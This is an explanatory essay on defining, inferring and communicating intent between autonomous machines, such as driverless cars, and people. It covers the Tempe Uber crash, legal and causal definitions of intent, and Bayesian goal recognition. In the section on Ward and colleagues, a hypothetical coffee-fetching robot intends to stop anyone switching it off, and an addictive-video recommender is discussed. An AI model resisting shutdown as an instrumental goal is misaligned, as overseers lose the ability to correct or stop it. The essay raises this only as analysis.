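# Identifying and Communicating Intent Between Autonomous Machines and People

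## Cyber-physical systems, people and the need to know intent

When a driverless car approaches a crosswalk where a person is standing at the kerb, its software has to estimate whether she is about to cross or is only waiting for a bus. She has to judge whether the car is going to stop and, if it slows, whether it is slowing for her or for the junction beyond. Neither can predict the other in isolation, because what each does next depends partly on what it expects the other to do. If she thinks the car will yield, she steps out, and if the software predicts that she will, the car brakes. Human drivers and pedestrians coordinate through glances, gestures and small changes of speed. When software does the driving, some of those signals disappear, so the car and the pedestrian each need other ways to work out what the other is going to do.

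The same difficulty arises between a warehouse robot and the worker beside it, a delivery drone and the people in the garden below, or an automated plant and its operator. These machines are all cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical processes. Thompson, Reimann and colleagues (2018), in *Platforms4CPS. Key Outcomes and Recommendations*, compared several published definitions and found that they share sensing, computation, networking and actuation (the brakes, motors and valves through which software moves things), combined to perform some physical action. In *Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of introductory slides, Törngren (2017) describes a range from pacemakers to a national power grid.

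### Agents, plans and intent

An agent is a person or machine that chooses among actions based on what it perceives, so the pedestrian and the car at the crosswalk are both agents. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, use the word more narrowly, for AI systems only, and count the thermostat as the simplest kind.

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, but not why. An example is "slow to walking pace when someone stands within a metre of the kerb". Two cars could follow that rule for different reasons, one because its designers wanted to protect pedestrians and the other because its designers wanted to spare passengers a hard stop. The difference might only become apparent when the second car was empty and its reason for slowing no longer applied.

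A goal is an outcome that an agent may try to bring about, such as being on the far side of the road. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to achieve the goal, such as letting the car pass, looking left again and then walking. Intent, or intention, is the outcome for which an agent acts or refrains from acting. Inaction is choosing not to act when one could have acted. A woman who stands still at the kerb because she wants the car to go first is choosing inaction, and she has an intent just as she would if she walked. If the car stops for her and the van behind has to brake as well, the van's delay is a side effect, since it was no part of the reason for stopping.

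Psychologists treat intent as a mental state. Formal definitions of intention mostly try to avoid the question of whether a machine can have such a state. For a pedestrian, it is enough that an autonomous car's behaviour is organised around some outcome, and that knowing the outcome helps her predict what the car will do.

### A path is not an intent

Forecasting where someone will be differs from identifying what she is trying to do. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crossing intention, the pedestrian's internal decision to cross, from crossing prediction, a forecast of her presence on the road.

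A pedestrian's intent does not always match their predicted path. Suppose a woman at the kerb has decided to cross and is waiting for the car to pass. A perfect forecast of her path over the next three seconds would show her standing still, yet she may step out the moment the car slows. Someone else may walk into the road to get round a puddle, with no wish to reach the other side. The path is what matters when the car must decide whether to brake within the next second. Intent becomes useful when the situation is about to change, often because of something the car itself does. Ashayer and colleagues point out that misjudging intent can lead to unsafe actions or unnecessary hesitation, and hold that both raise the risk of an accident.

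Some researchers use "intent" for both a planned movement and the outcome behind it. In *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, a review of robots in bodily contact with people, Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025) use the word for whatever underlying variables help to predict a partner's movements and forces. The lowest level is a desired trajectory. The next includes goals, such as turning left or handing over an object, and roles, such as leader or follower. The highest includes plans and preferences. This broad usage makes sense for a robot holding one end of a table, because its controller mainly needs to predict the next half-second of pushing and pulling. But the review also warns that one motion can serve different goals, which is a good reason not to treat a trajectory as if it were the intended outcome.

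The terminology for machine intent is no more consistent. Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, reviewed 77 papers on how robots can show people what they are about to do. They judged the term "robot motion intent" vague and not clearly defined, and found researchers studying much the same thing under names like "situational awareness" and "forthcoming operation".

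A fatal crash in Arizona illustrates how a real car's software assigned goals to road users. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed how the software predicted paths. The software classified each detected object, for example as a vehicle, bicyclist or pedestrian, then generated possible trajectories from the object's tracking history and the typical goal of its class. It generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying the person as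 a pedestrian.

In the Tempe crash, the car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then switched between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each new label erased her tracking history. The software treated her as stationary when it labelled her an unknown object. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed she was travelling along the lane next to the car's, because that is where vehicles and bicycles would normally be going. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

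Failure to read intent seems to explain only part of this crash. Simply extrapolating her path would probably have shown in good time that she would enter the car's lane. Uber later made such extrapolation easier by changing the software to keep the tracking history when the label changes. The NTSB also faulted the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, and Uber's oversight of its operators. Still, the assumed goals did some harm, because the software based a goal on a stereotype and, without the tracking history, had little evidence of movement to weigh against it.

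### The 2017 workshop

Nine months before that crash, on 2 June 2017, 22 people met at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, to discuss the foundations of cyber-physical systems and what was missing from them. Platforms4CPS, a two-year project with seven partners and just under a million euros from the European Commission, organised the meeting. The participants came from fields such as car making, rail, aerospace, health and telecommunications, and included control engineers, security researchers and specialists in human-centred design.

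They worked in the "world café" format, in which groups rotate among tables and a chair at each table poses prepared questions and sums up what the groups say. The ninety-minute morning session had four tables, one of them on "Humans as part of CPS". Vladimir Cvetkovic, a KTH professor, chaired that table. He had also given one of the short opening talks, on frameworks for "cyber-physical-human systems".

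*Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Törngren's written summary of the day, reports that engineers in the field had worked a great deal on communication, but mainly between technical systems. Participants at the table wanted them to extend this work to communication between those systems and people. The key concept for both kinds of communication was intent, which the summary defines as "the understanding of what drives the actions or inactions of an agent". It therefore describes a "clear need" for methods to specify and identify intent, and for protocols to communicate it. The participants also asked for broader education in how people and machines interact, and for ways to detect when people deviate from their normal behaviour, especially when this affects how a system functions.

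The summary sets an agenda but does not describe how to specify an intent, propose an algorithm for identifying one, or sketch what a protocol would carry. Its definition of intent is also loose. Read literally, it makes intent an understanding held by the observer, when the intent that observers want to identify belongs to the agent. "What drives" an action also includes causes that are nobody's purpose, such as a faulty sensor that makes a car brake. The narrower definition, the outcome for the sake of which an agent acts or refrains from acting, excludes such causes.

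The claim that research neglected people also rested more on experts' impressions than on a count. The participants noted that most recent research roadmaps stressed the importance of people, but added that "it is our understanding" that few projects were doing anything about it. *Short summary from the Cyber-Physical Human systems theme*, Cvetkovic and Törngren's one-page version of the same points, still has a placeholder where the references to those roadmaps should be. The claim may well have been right about one engineering community, but it was less true of robotics as a whole. Li and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which a robot projected its intentions onto the floor it shared with people. Pascher and colleagues excluded 305 of the 822 papers they screened for their review because those papers dealt with the opposite direction, people conveying their intent to robots.

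The call seems to have become less specific afterwards. The project's 2018 recommendations listed "Humans-in-the-Loop" as one of four research challenges, and Thompson and colleagues proposed funding work that joins human factors to the engineering of these systems. That entry does not mention intent. Seven years later, *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) still listed two-way communication of intent between people and machines among the complex issues that engineers have to address. The paper is a research plan for a doctoral thesis, and such plans tend to present their topics as unresolved, but it is at least a sign that the problem remained open.

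### Bystander, co-worker, joint controller

How much a person and a machine need to know about each other's intent depends on how they are related. Li and colleagues, building on a review by Pascher's group, distinguish three relations. The person is a bystander when the two pursue independent goals in a shared space, a co-worker when they divide the subtasks of a common goal, and a joint controller when they control one task together in real time.

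The person at the crosswalk is a bystander. She needs to know whether and where the car will stop, early enough to act on it, but not its destination or why it took this street. The car also needs little information from her, chiefly whether she means to enter the road before it has passed. Bystanders are usually busy with something else, and Pascher and colleagues note that people outside the robot's task often need a cue that draws their attention before they can take in any message about its motion. Li's group gives the example of a delivery drone that beeps at intervals as it descends into a yard. The beeps alert people nearby to its presence but convey little else.

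Now suppose the person at the kerb is the car's next passenger. The two have a common goal, and each has a part in reaching it: the car has to pull up somewhere safe and the passenger has to walk to that spot. She is now a co-worker, and she needs to know which step the machine will take next and when it will be ready for hers. In a study that Pascher's group describes, a robot and a person picked objects from the same set of bins, and a display on the robot showed the number of the bin it would approach next, so that the person could keep out of its way. Physical contact raises the demands. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work around people, separates tasks in which the two only share a workspace from those in which they hand over an object or hold a bucket together. In the first kind the robot's main duty is to avoid collisions. In the second it has to match the person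 in both place and timing. (The labels vary from one research group to another. For Pascher's group a "coworker" has a separate task, which may or may not serve the same larger goal.)

Once inside, the passenger may share control of the car. In another example from Li and colleagues, a car proposes taking the highway to the airport, but the driver prefers city streets. The car displays both routes with their times and costs, and the driver accepts the proposal or overrides it. To decide, she needs to know the car's goal and the basis for its proposal, not just its next manoeuvre. The car also needs information about what she wants from the trip.

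Both also need to know who is in charge of what at any given moment. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) separates status updates from control. Status updates flow mainly one way and make people aware of the system's condition. Control requires two-way negotiation, in which the human sets the level of automation, divides up responsibilities and authorises restarts after failures. Where person and machine are physically coupled, as when they carry a load together, the forces they apply both perform the task and communicate intent. Cardona and colleagues warn that mismatched intents can make the system unstable.

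Supervisors sit at the edge of this third relation. They mostly watch, but they have to be ready to take over, and at that moment they become joint controllers with very little time to catch up. They are also the people roboticists have studied most: an observer of this sort appears in 47 of the 77 papers that Pascher's group reviewed, a bystander in 17. (The review left out work on automated vehicles, so the second figure says little about research on pedestrians.)

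The operator in the Tempe car was there to supervise the software. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began a one-second phase that Uber called action suppression, in which it held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. NTSB found that the system gave the operator no alert when this phase began, and the first sound came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman. An earlier alert might not have saved her, since the operator had been looking down until about a second before the crash, but the design relied on the operator to step in without telling her that the car was holding off braking.

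### Four tasks

Helping cars and pedestrians, or robots and their co-workers, know each other's intent involves four tasks: defining intent, inferring it, conveying it and checking it. A definition makes it a matter of fact whether a car slowed to let someone cross. People or software must then infer intent from behaviour, including behaviour as uninformative as standing at a kerb. Agents can also convey intent, such as when a pedestrian waves a car on, a car brakes early or lights up an external display, or two cars exchange messages that no person sees. Checking is necessary because a car can signal that it is yielding and keep moving, either through a fault or because someone designed it to bluff. The workshop's call for specification, identification and communication corresponds to defining, inferring and conveying. It did not include checking, except perhaps in its request for ways to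 detect deviations from normal behaviour, which concerned only people.

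## What it means for an agent to intend an outcome

Suppose a self-driving car goes through a crosswalk without slowing, and a woman at the kerb stays where she is. The car may have intended to keep her there, or her staying may have been a side effect of another aim, such as keeping to a schedule. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of intent precise enough to apply to software. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have each proposed definitions.

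The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes three forms of intention, and philosophers try to explain what unites them. A person can intend to do something tomorrow, do something intentionally, or act with a further intention, as when she presses a crossing button to stop the traffic. Theories of planning start from intentions for the future. The causal definitions below deal with the further intention, the outcome an agent acts to bring about.

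### Commitment to a plan

Many philosophers have reduced intention to desire and belief. On that view, the woman intends to cross if she wants to be on the far side and believes that walking will get her there. Bratman, who became the best-known opponent of this reduction, names several of its defenders in *Two Faces of Intention*. He treats intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out, as Rao and Georgeff explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991). The woman's plan is partial because she may have decided to cross here but not when to step out or how fast to walk.

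An agent can desire some combinations of outcomes that it cannot consistently commit to. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of someone in London who can want to fly to both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow but cannot consistently intend both. An agent that intends an end must also intend the steps it believes necessary for it, which Bratman calls means-end coherence. Because a committed agent does not constantly reconsider, other people can plan around what it has decided.

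Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), formalised this idea in a logic. They analyse intention as a chosen goal plus the conditions under which the agent may drop it. For example, a driverless taxi might have the goal of collecting a passenger. If its commitment is what Rao and Georgeff call fanatical, it keeps the goal until it believes that she is aboard or that it cannot reach her. With a weaker, "relativized" commitment, it would also drop the goal if the reason for it disappeared, such as when she cancelled the booking. Under this logic, an agent that reaches its goal by a fluke rather than through its plan has not brought the goal about intentionally.

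A commitment does not settle when to act on it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that a standing intention can lie dormant or be deferred, and counts deliberate restraint as one of the ways an agent can behave. (The paper is purely theoretical and reports no experiments.)

Engineers built a family of systems on these ideas, with beliefs, desires and intentions as separate parts of the program. An observer can largely find out what such an agent intends by looking it up in the program. This helps little with a controller that learned its behaviour from data and has no separate part for intentions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, also object that these frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion without explaining it. A different kind of definition is needed to identify which of an action's many results the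 agent was trying to bring about.

### Direct intent and foreseen side effects in law

Criminal courts regularly face this problem because the same death can be murder or an accident, depending on what the defendant was trying to do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) quotes a definition the philosopher Antony Duff gave in 1990. An agent intends a result if she wants it, believes her action might produce it, and acts because of that belief. Duff also proposed a test of failure, under which she intends an effect if, at the time, she would consider the action a failure without it. Suppose a woman steps out to catch a bus, and a car brakes hard for her, spilling a passenger's coffee. She did not intend the spill, because she would not have considered her action a failure without it.

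In law, an agent has direct intent when it aims at a result. In the Model Penal Code, on which many American states base their criminal law, the term is "conscious object". The agent does not have to like the result, or even think it probable. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits, he intended to hit, since otherwise anyone could attempt long shots with impunity. Direct intent also covers the means an agent uses to reach its goal. In 1960 an English court held that a man who wanted to expose corruption, and bribed a mayor to do so, had intended to corrupt a public official.

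Foreseen side effects fall under oblique intent. In the standard example, from the Law Commission of England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Under the Model Penal Code he kills "knowingly", one level below purpose. In England a jury may find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he realized this, and that can be enough for murder.

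Ashton defines oblique intent for software so that an agent obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect is almost certain given the action, or almost certain given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers cases such as a bomb that goes off only one time in ten. Planting it makes the deaths unlikely, but they are almost certain if it explodes as the bomber wants. The legal scholar J. C. Smith wanted an exception for people who act to prevent the very harm in question, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will injure the child but the fire would kill.

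Ashton's definition of direct intent is less successful. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that the action could cause it, and aimed at it. But an agent meets the last requirement if any available alternative was less likely to produce the result. Ashton defends this clause by saying it reflects what courts do when they cannot directly observe a defendant's thoughts. Taken literally, though, it makes the passengers' deaths directly intended, because the bomber could have left the bomb at home, which would have made their deaths less likely. Almost any foreseen and avoidable side effect would count as directly intended for the same reason, so the definition would no longer separate aims from side effects.

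### A test based on what would have made no difference

Causal definitions try to recover that distinction by calculation. They use a causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others, to work out what would have happened had the agent acted differently. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adds probabilities for what the agent is unsure of and a utility that measures how much it values each way things could turn out. The paper assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome.

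In their main example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies, loses 200 if he goes to jail, and gains nothing from Sibella's death. He would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

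The simple rule fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis. Even if one victim's death were already settled, he would plant the bomb to kill the other, so the rule implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead test sets of variables. They hold a set at the values it would take if Louis planted the bomb, and check whether not planting it is then at least as good for him. It is when both deaths are held fixed, so he intends both. They also require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would pass the test. This excludes Sibella's death in the first version of the story, where fixing Rufus's death is enough.

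The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst compares. Suppose a philanthropist can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs 1 to run, so the programmes are worth 8 and 6, and he picks the first. If he were guaranteed the 5 schools whatever he did, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch, which suggests that he intended only the schools. If his only alternative is to do nothing, guaranteeing just the schools or just the clinics would not make him indifferent, so he counts as intending both, which seems right. The definition therefore includes a "reference set" of alternatives, often just the default action of doing nothing. The reference set can never contain the action under examination, so if the agent did nothing, the analyst has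 to include something else. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this can include whatever society regards as the moral choice.

So far the definition identifies only which variable the agent was trying to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies during the operation, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step. The agent intends the value with the highest expected utility among those it thinks the variable could take, which here is survival.

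Whether Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an outcome as intended can depend on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent", but this means a manufacturer could choose the model that suits it.

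### Guaranteeing the outcome under another policy

Ward and colleagues keep the counterfactual idea but apply it to particular outcomes. In their first, informal definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the car were going to be destroyed whether or not he lit the fire. He would still want to light it, because otherwise he would get no money, so destroying the car was a side effect. Now suppose instead that the insurer were going to pay him either way. Leaving the garage alone would then be just as good for him, so he intended to get the money.

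In the second example, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving with surgery and no chance without it, and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because guaranteeing death without surgery would not make withholding surgery any more attractive. If the patient had lived, the robot would have intended that outcome, because guaranteed survival without surgery would have removed its reason to operate.

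Two refinements complete the definition. First, the test has to guarantee a set of outcomes, as with Louis. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single reason would have been enough. Second, the test guarantees an outcome only in some circumstances, which Ward and colleagues call settings. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy wanted that to happen but did not intentionally cause it.

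In simplified notation, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ in the reference set for which

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W)

EU stands for expected utility. Y is a set of variables that includes the one in question, and W is a collection of settings that includes the actual one. The left side is the expected utility of π, the policy the agent follows. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative policy if, in the settings in W, the variables in Y took the values they would have had under π. The minimality condition is that no smaller Y and no smaller W would satisfy the inequality. Without it, Alice would count as intending to receive the charity's newsletter, which arrives along with the things she wanted.

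Ward and colleagues found two faults in the second step of the earlier definition. It can count an agent as intending something that it cannot influence, and it can leave out the actual reason for acting when a better result was possible. They illustrate both with a recommender system that tries to maximise viewing time by showing addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the system. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system therefore intends the user to watch only when he is asleep. Under the new definition, it intends him to watch when its choice of video makes the difference, but not when he falls asleep. They also prove that whenever an agent intends an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

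The definition also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot whose job is to fetch coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and keep anyone from switching it off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any that were guaranteed to happen anyway. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals, and they worry about them because steps like avoiding shutdown are useful for many final goals. Ward and colleagues formally link intent to instrumental goals. In a diagram of causes, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through the outcome to its utility, and an earlier formal account of instrumental goals by Everitt and colleagues requires the same path. Whether the agent does intend the outcome also depends on the probabilities and utilities in the model.

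### When a car does not slow

The same test works for inaction. Suppose arriving on time is worth 10 to the car at the crosswalk and arriving late is worth 0. The car does not slow down, the woman waits, and the car arrives on time. The alternative is to slow down.

In the first case, slowing by itself would make the car late, whatever she did. In the second, slowing would cost almost no time, but she would take it as an invitation and step out, and the car would be late because it had to stop for her.

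| What the car does | Case 1: slowing itself makes it late | Case 2: slowing makes it late because she steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Does not slow | 10 | 10 |
| Slows | 0 | 0 |
| Slows, with punctuality guaranteed | 10 | 10 |
| Slows, with her waiting guaranteed | 0 | 10 |

In both cases, if the car were guaranteed to be on time, slowing would be as good as not slowing, so the car intends to be on time. In case 1, guaranteeing that she waits leaves the value of slowing at 0, because the car would still be late, so her waiting is a side effect. In case 2, the same guarantee raises the value of slowing to 10, so the car intends her to wait as a means of being on time.

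A bystander would see the same thing in both cases, but the cars would respond differently to some changes. If another way to hold her back were available, such as a horn, the second car would have a reason to use it, while the first would gain nothing from it. Both would be willing to slow if the schedule had plenty of slack.

The calculation is the same whether "not slowing" is an act or an omission, because it needs only a policy and an alternative that the car could have followed. A car with failed brakes had no alternative, so it intended nothing by driving on. Criminal law treats omissions differently. Ashton notes that failing to act can amount to murder only if the person had a duty of care towards the victim. A traffic rule that requires cars to yield at crosswalks is a fairly natural reason to include slowing in the reference set.

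Inaction does expose an awkward feature of the definition, which identifies an agent's reasons but does not rank them. Acting usually has some drawback that doing nothing avoids. Suppose brake wear also lowers the value of slowing by 1. In case 1, guaranteed punctuality now raises the value of slowing only to 9, which falls short of 10, so the inequality holds only if the brakes are also guaranteed not to wear. The car then intends both to be punctual and to spare its brakes, although the first reason is ten times as heavy as the second.

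Counterfactual accounts of intent also leave out oblique intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the bomb on the aircraft. Under that definition the bomber does not intend the deaths, so Ashton proposed a separate definition of oblique intent to supplement it. *Contrastive Intentions*, a philosophical paper that treats intention as relative to the alternatives, contains a case that raises a similar problem for Ward and colleagues' test. A billionaire pays Ben to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben finds out that a family is inside and does not want to kill them, but keeps pumping for the money. Even if the family were going to die anyway, Ben would lose his fee by stopping, so the test treats their deaths as a side effect.

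The two standards seem to suit different purposes. Direct intent better predicts what an agent will do next, because it shows what would make the agent change course. Blame also depends on what the agent knew would happen. In case 1, if the software had calculated that she would have to jump back, the car's designers could not excuse themselves by saying that making her wait was only a side effect.

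### Beliefs and repeated decisions

The definition relies on the agent's own beliefs. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he loses control of the car out of nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend it by losing control, because he did not know who was in the road. Similarly, the software in the Tempe crash never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so it could not have been aiming at an outcome for a pedestrian. This does not excuse the design, since the law has the categories of recklessness and negligence for people who cause harm without intending it.

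Outsiders struggle to find out what a machine believes. Ashton is optimistic, arguing that investigators can inspect an algorithm in a way they cannot inspect a defendant's mind. This is true of planners with explicit predictions and cost functions but much less so of large neural networks, and Ward and colleagues concede that the causal models inside real AI systems are hard to examine. They offer a second definition that relies only on how behaviour changes when someone holds an outcome fixed, and prove that it agrees with the first for an agent that responds optimally to every such change. Ashton also worries that software could escape a finding of intent because its estimates of what its actions will cause are conveniently wrong. Courts have sometimes treated the human version of this, wilful blindness, as equivalent to knowledge.

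Ward and colleagues also restrict their definition to a single decision, whereas a car decides many times a second. They reply that the single decision can be the choice of a whole policy, which fixes what the agent will do in every later situation. They think this captures commitment, and Ashton likewise argues that software deployed with a fixed policy is committed to its future conduct. The reply works for a car whose software stays the same throughout a trip, but it does not capture Bratman's kind of intention, which an agent forms, keeps and sometimes abandons over time.

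A deeper difficulty is that the pedestrian also makes a choice, which depends on what she expects the car to do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for modelling several agents who respond to each other's policies, and shows that it covers the earlier causal models used to define blame and intention. In such a model, whether the car intends her to wait can depend on the pattern of behaviour that the agents have settled into. If local pedestrians always wait, even for cars that slow, her waiting does not depend on the car's choice, so the car cannot intend it. In a town where people step out whenever a car slows, the same car with the same policy could intend her to wait.

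### Learned policies without a plan

Some machines appear to have no beliefs about consequences. In reinforcement learning, software learns which action to take in each situation by trying actions and receiving rewards. "Model-free" software never builds a model that predicts what its actions will do. Once trained, it in effect looks up the current situation to pick an action. If intending an outcome requires foreseeing it, such an agent would seem to intend no outcomes.

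Ashton and Franklin argue that a model-free agent can intend an outcome. They compare such agents to fast, habitual human thinking, and point out that philosophers often count habitual actions as intentional even without deliberation. They then apply Duff's three conditions. An agent rewarded for a result can be said to want it. Training makes actions that tend to produce the result more likely, which stands in for the belief that they produce it. And the agent acts as it does because of this training. They admit that "perhaps we are stretching belief too far", and suggest using Duff's test of failure instead for agents that estimate future reward. A result that leaves the agent with less reward than it expected would count as a disappointment, and so as evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

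Ashton and Franklin conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that model-free agents may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained them. This seems reasonable, since that environment contains the causes and effects that shaped the policy. But it makes intent hard to establish on the street, where nobody has access to the training data. The reward is also an imperfect guide to intent, because an agent can learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward in training. Ashton and Franklin also warn that an agent that cannot predict its effects cannot explain its behaviour, and that an instruction such as "do not lie" is difficult to convey to it.

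### Mental words for machines

Words such as "believes" and "intends" also carry associations, and Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's warning against applying them loosely to AI systems. They note that careful researchers prefer to say that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, but reply that a definition with a behavioural test makes the familiar word precise. Ashton adds that people already speak of intent where no single human mind is behind it. Companies can commit crimes, crows in New Caledonia shape hooks from sticks to pull out grubs, and swarming bees send scouts to compare nest sites.

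The reply succeeds, but it makes intent easy to attribute. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may apply to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat switches the heating off when something else warms the room, so by that definition it plausibly intends the room to be warm. Saying that a car intends to arrive on time, in this sense, describes when it would change its behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness or guilt. People outside the field may well take it to mean more. A 2021 study by Markus Kneer, which Ashton and Franklin cite, found that laypeople were comfortable describing algorithms as deceptive, which ordinarily implies an intention to mislead.

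## Inferring a goal from what an agent does or does not do

Causal definitions of intent start from an agent's beliefs and utilities. A car approaching a crosswalk cannot observe these directly in a woman at the kerb, so its software has to infer her goal from her behaviour. Researchers call this goal recognition. It requires a list of goals she might have, a record of what she has done so far, and a model of how a roughly rational person would pursue each goal. A goal becomes more probable if it predicts her behaviour better than the other goals on the list.

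### Bayes' rule at the kerb

Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / P(behaviour)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observation. P(behaviour | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would behave as she did. The result is the posterior. The denominator is the sum of prior times likelihood over every goal on the list, so the posteriors sum to 1.

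Suppose there is a bus stop beside the crosswalk, and 30% of the people on this stretch of pavement want to cross while 70% are waiting for a bus. (The numbers here are all invented.) The woman walks to the kerb, as would 80% of people who want to cross but only 20% of those waiting for a bus. Multiplying each group's share by its chance of walking to the kerb gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for crossing and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the bus. So the probability that she wants to cross rises from 0.3 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

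Then a safe gap opens in the traffic and she stands still. Someone who wants to cross would stand still 20% of the time, and someone waiting for a bus 90% of the time, so the probability that she wants to cross falls from 0.63 to 0.28. Without a gap, either would have stood still 90% of the time, and the probability would have stayed at 0.63.

The pedestrian stands still whether or not there is a gap in traffic. Inaction is evidence about her goal only when it is more likely under one goal than another, and the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the likelihoods, which is 2 to 9 with a gap and 1 to 1 without. Software that records "pedestrian stationary" but not the state of the traffic lacks the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

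Inaction is also more informative when acting would have been easy. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read stories about people who could share food or utensils. Participants took a refusal to share as stronger evidence of low desire when the two people were close, since sharing is less awkward for people who are close. Between people on formal terms, a refusal might only reflect the awkwardness of sharing a spoon.

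If the woman lets a second gap go by, applying the rule again lowers the probability of crossing to 0.08. This calculation treats the two refusals as independent evidence, which they may not be. She may walk slowly and need a longer gap than most people, which would explain both refusals.

### Inverse planning

Software can calculate likelihoods from a model of planning. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) does this for agents moving through simple mazes. Until an agent reaches its goal, each step north, south, east or west has a cost of 1, and each diagonal step has a cost of √2. Staying put also has a cost of 1, which represents a desire for continual progress. Standing still therefore adds to the total cost for an agent that hasn't reached its goal, but not for one that has, such as the woman waiting for a bus.

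For each goal, the model works out the cost of the best plan that begins with each available action. People do not always take the best action, so the model makes cheaper actions more probable without making them certain:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × Q(action, goal)) / the sum of the same expression over all available actions

Q is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that starts with that action and reaches the goal. β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the lowest-cost option.

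If the woman can only stand or walk, the likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.9 for standing still during a gap correspond to some particular value of β. Changing that value changes how much the software should learn from watching her stand there, starting from a probability of 0.63 that she wants to cross:

| β | Standing still, if she wants to cross | Standing still, if she is waiting for a bus | Probability that she wants to cross |
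|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Half the original | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Original | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Twice the original | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

If β is too high, one odd step can make the software almost rule out the agent's real goal. If β is too low, the software learns little from anything the agent does.

In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of agents and asked them to judge the agents' goals during and after the movement, and to predict what the agents would do next. The answers supported the idea that people themselves infer goals by roughly rational inference, at least in these simple displays. Because the experiments tested people's judgements, they do not show how often the method would work on a street.

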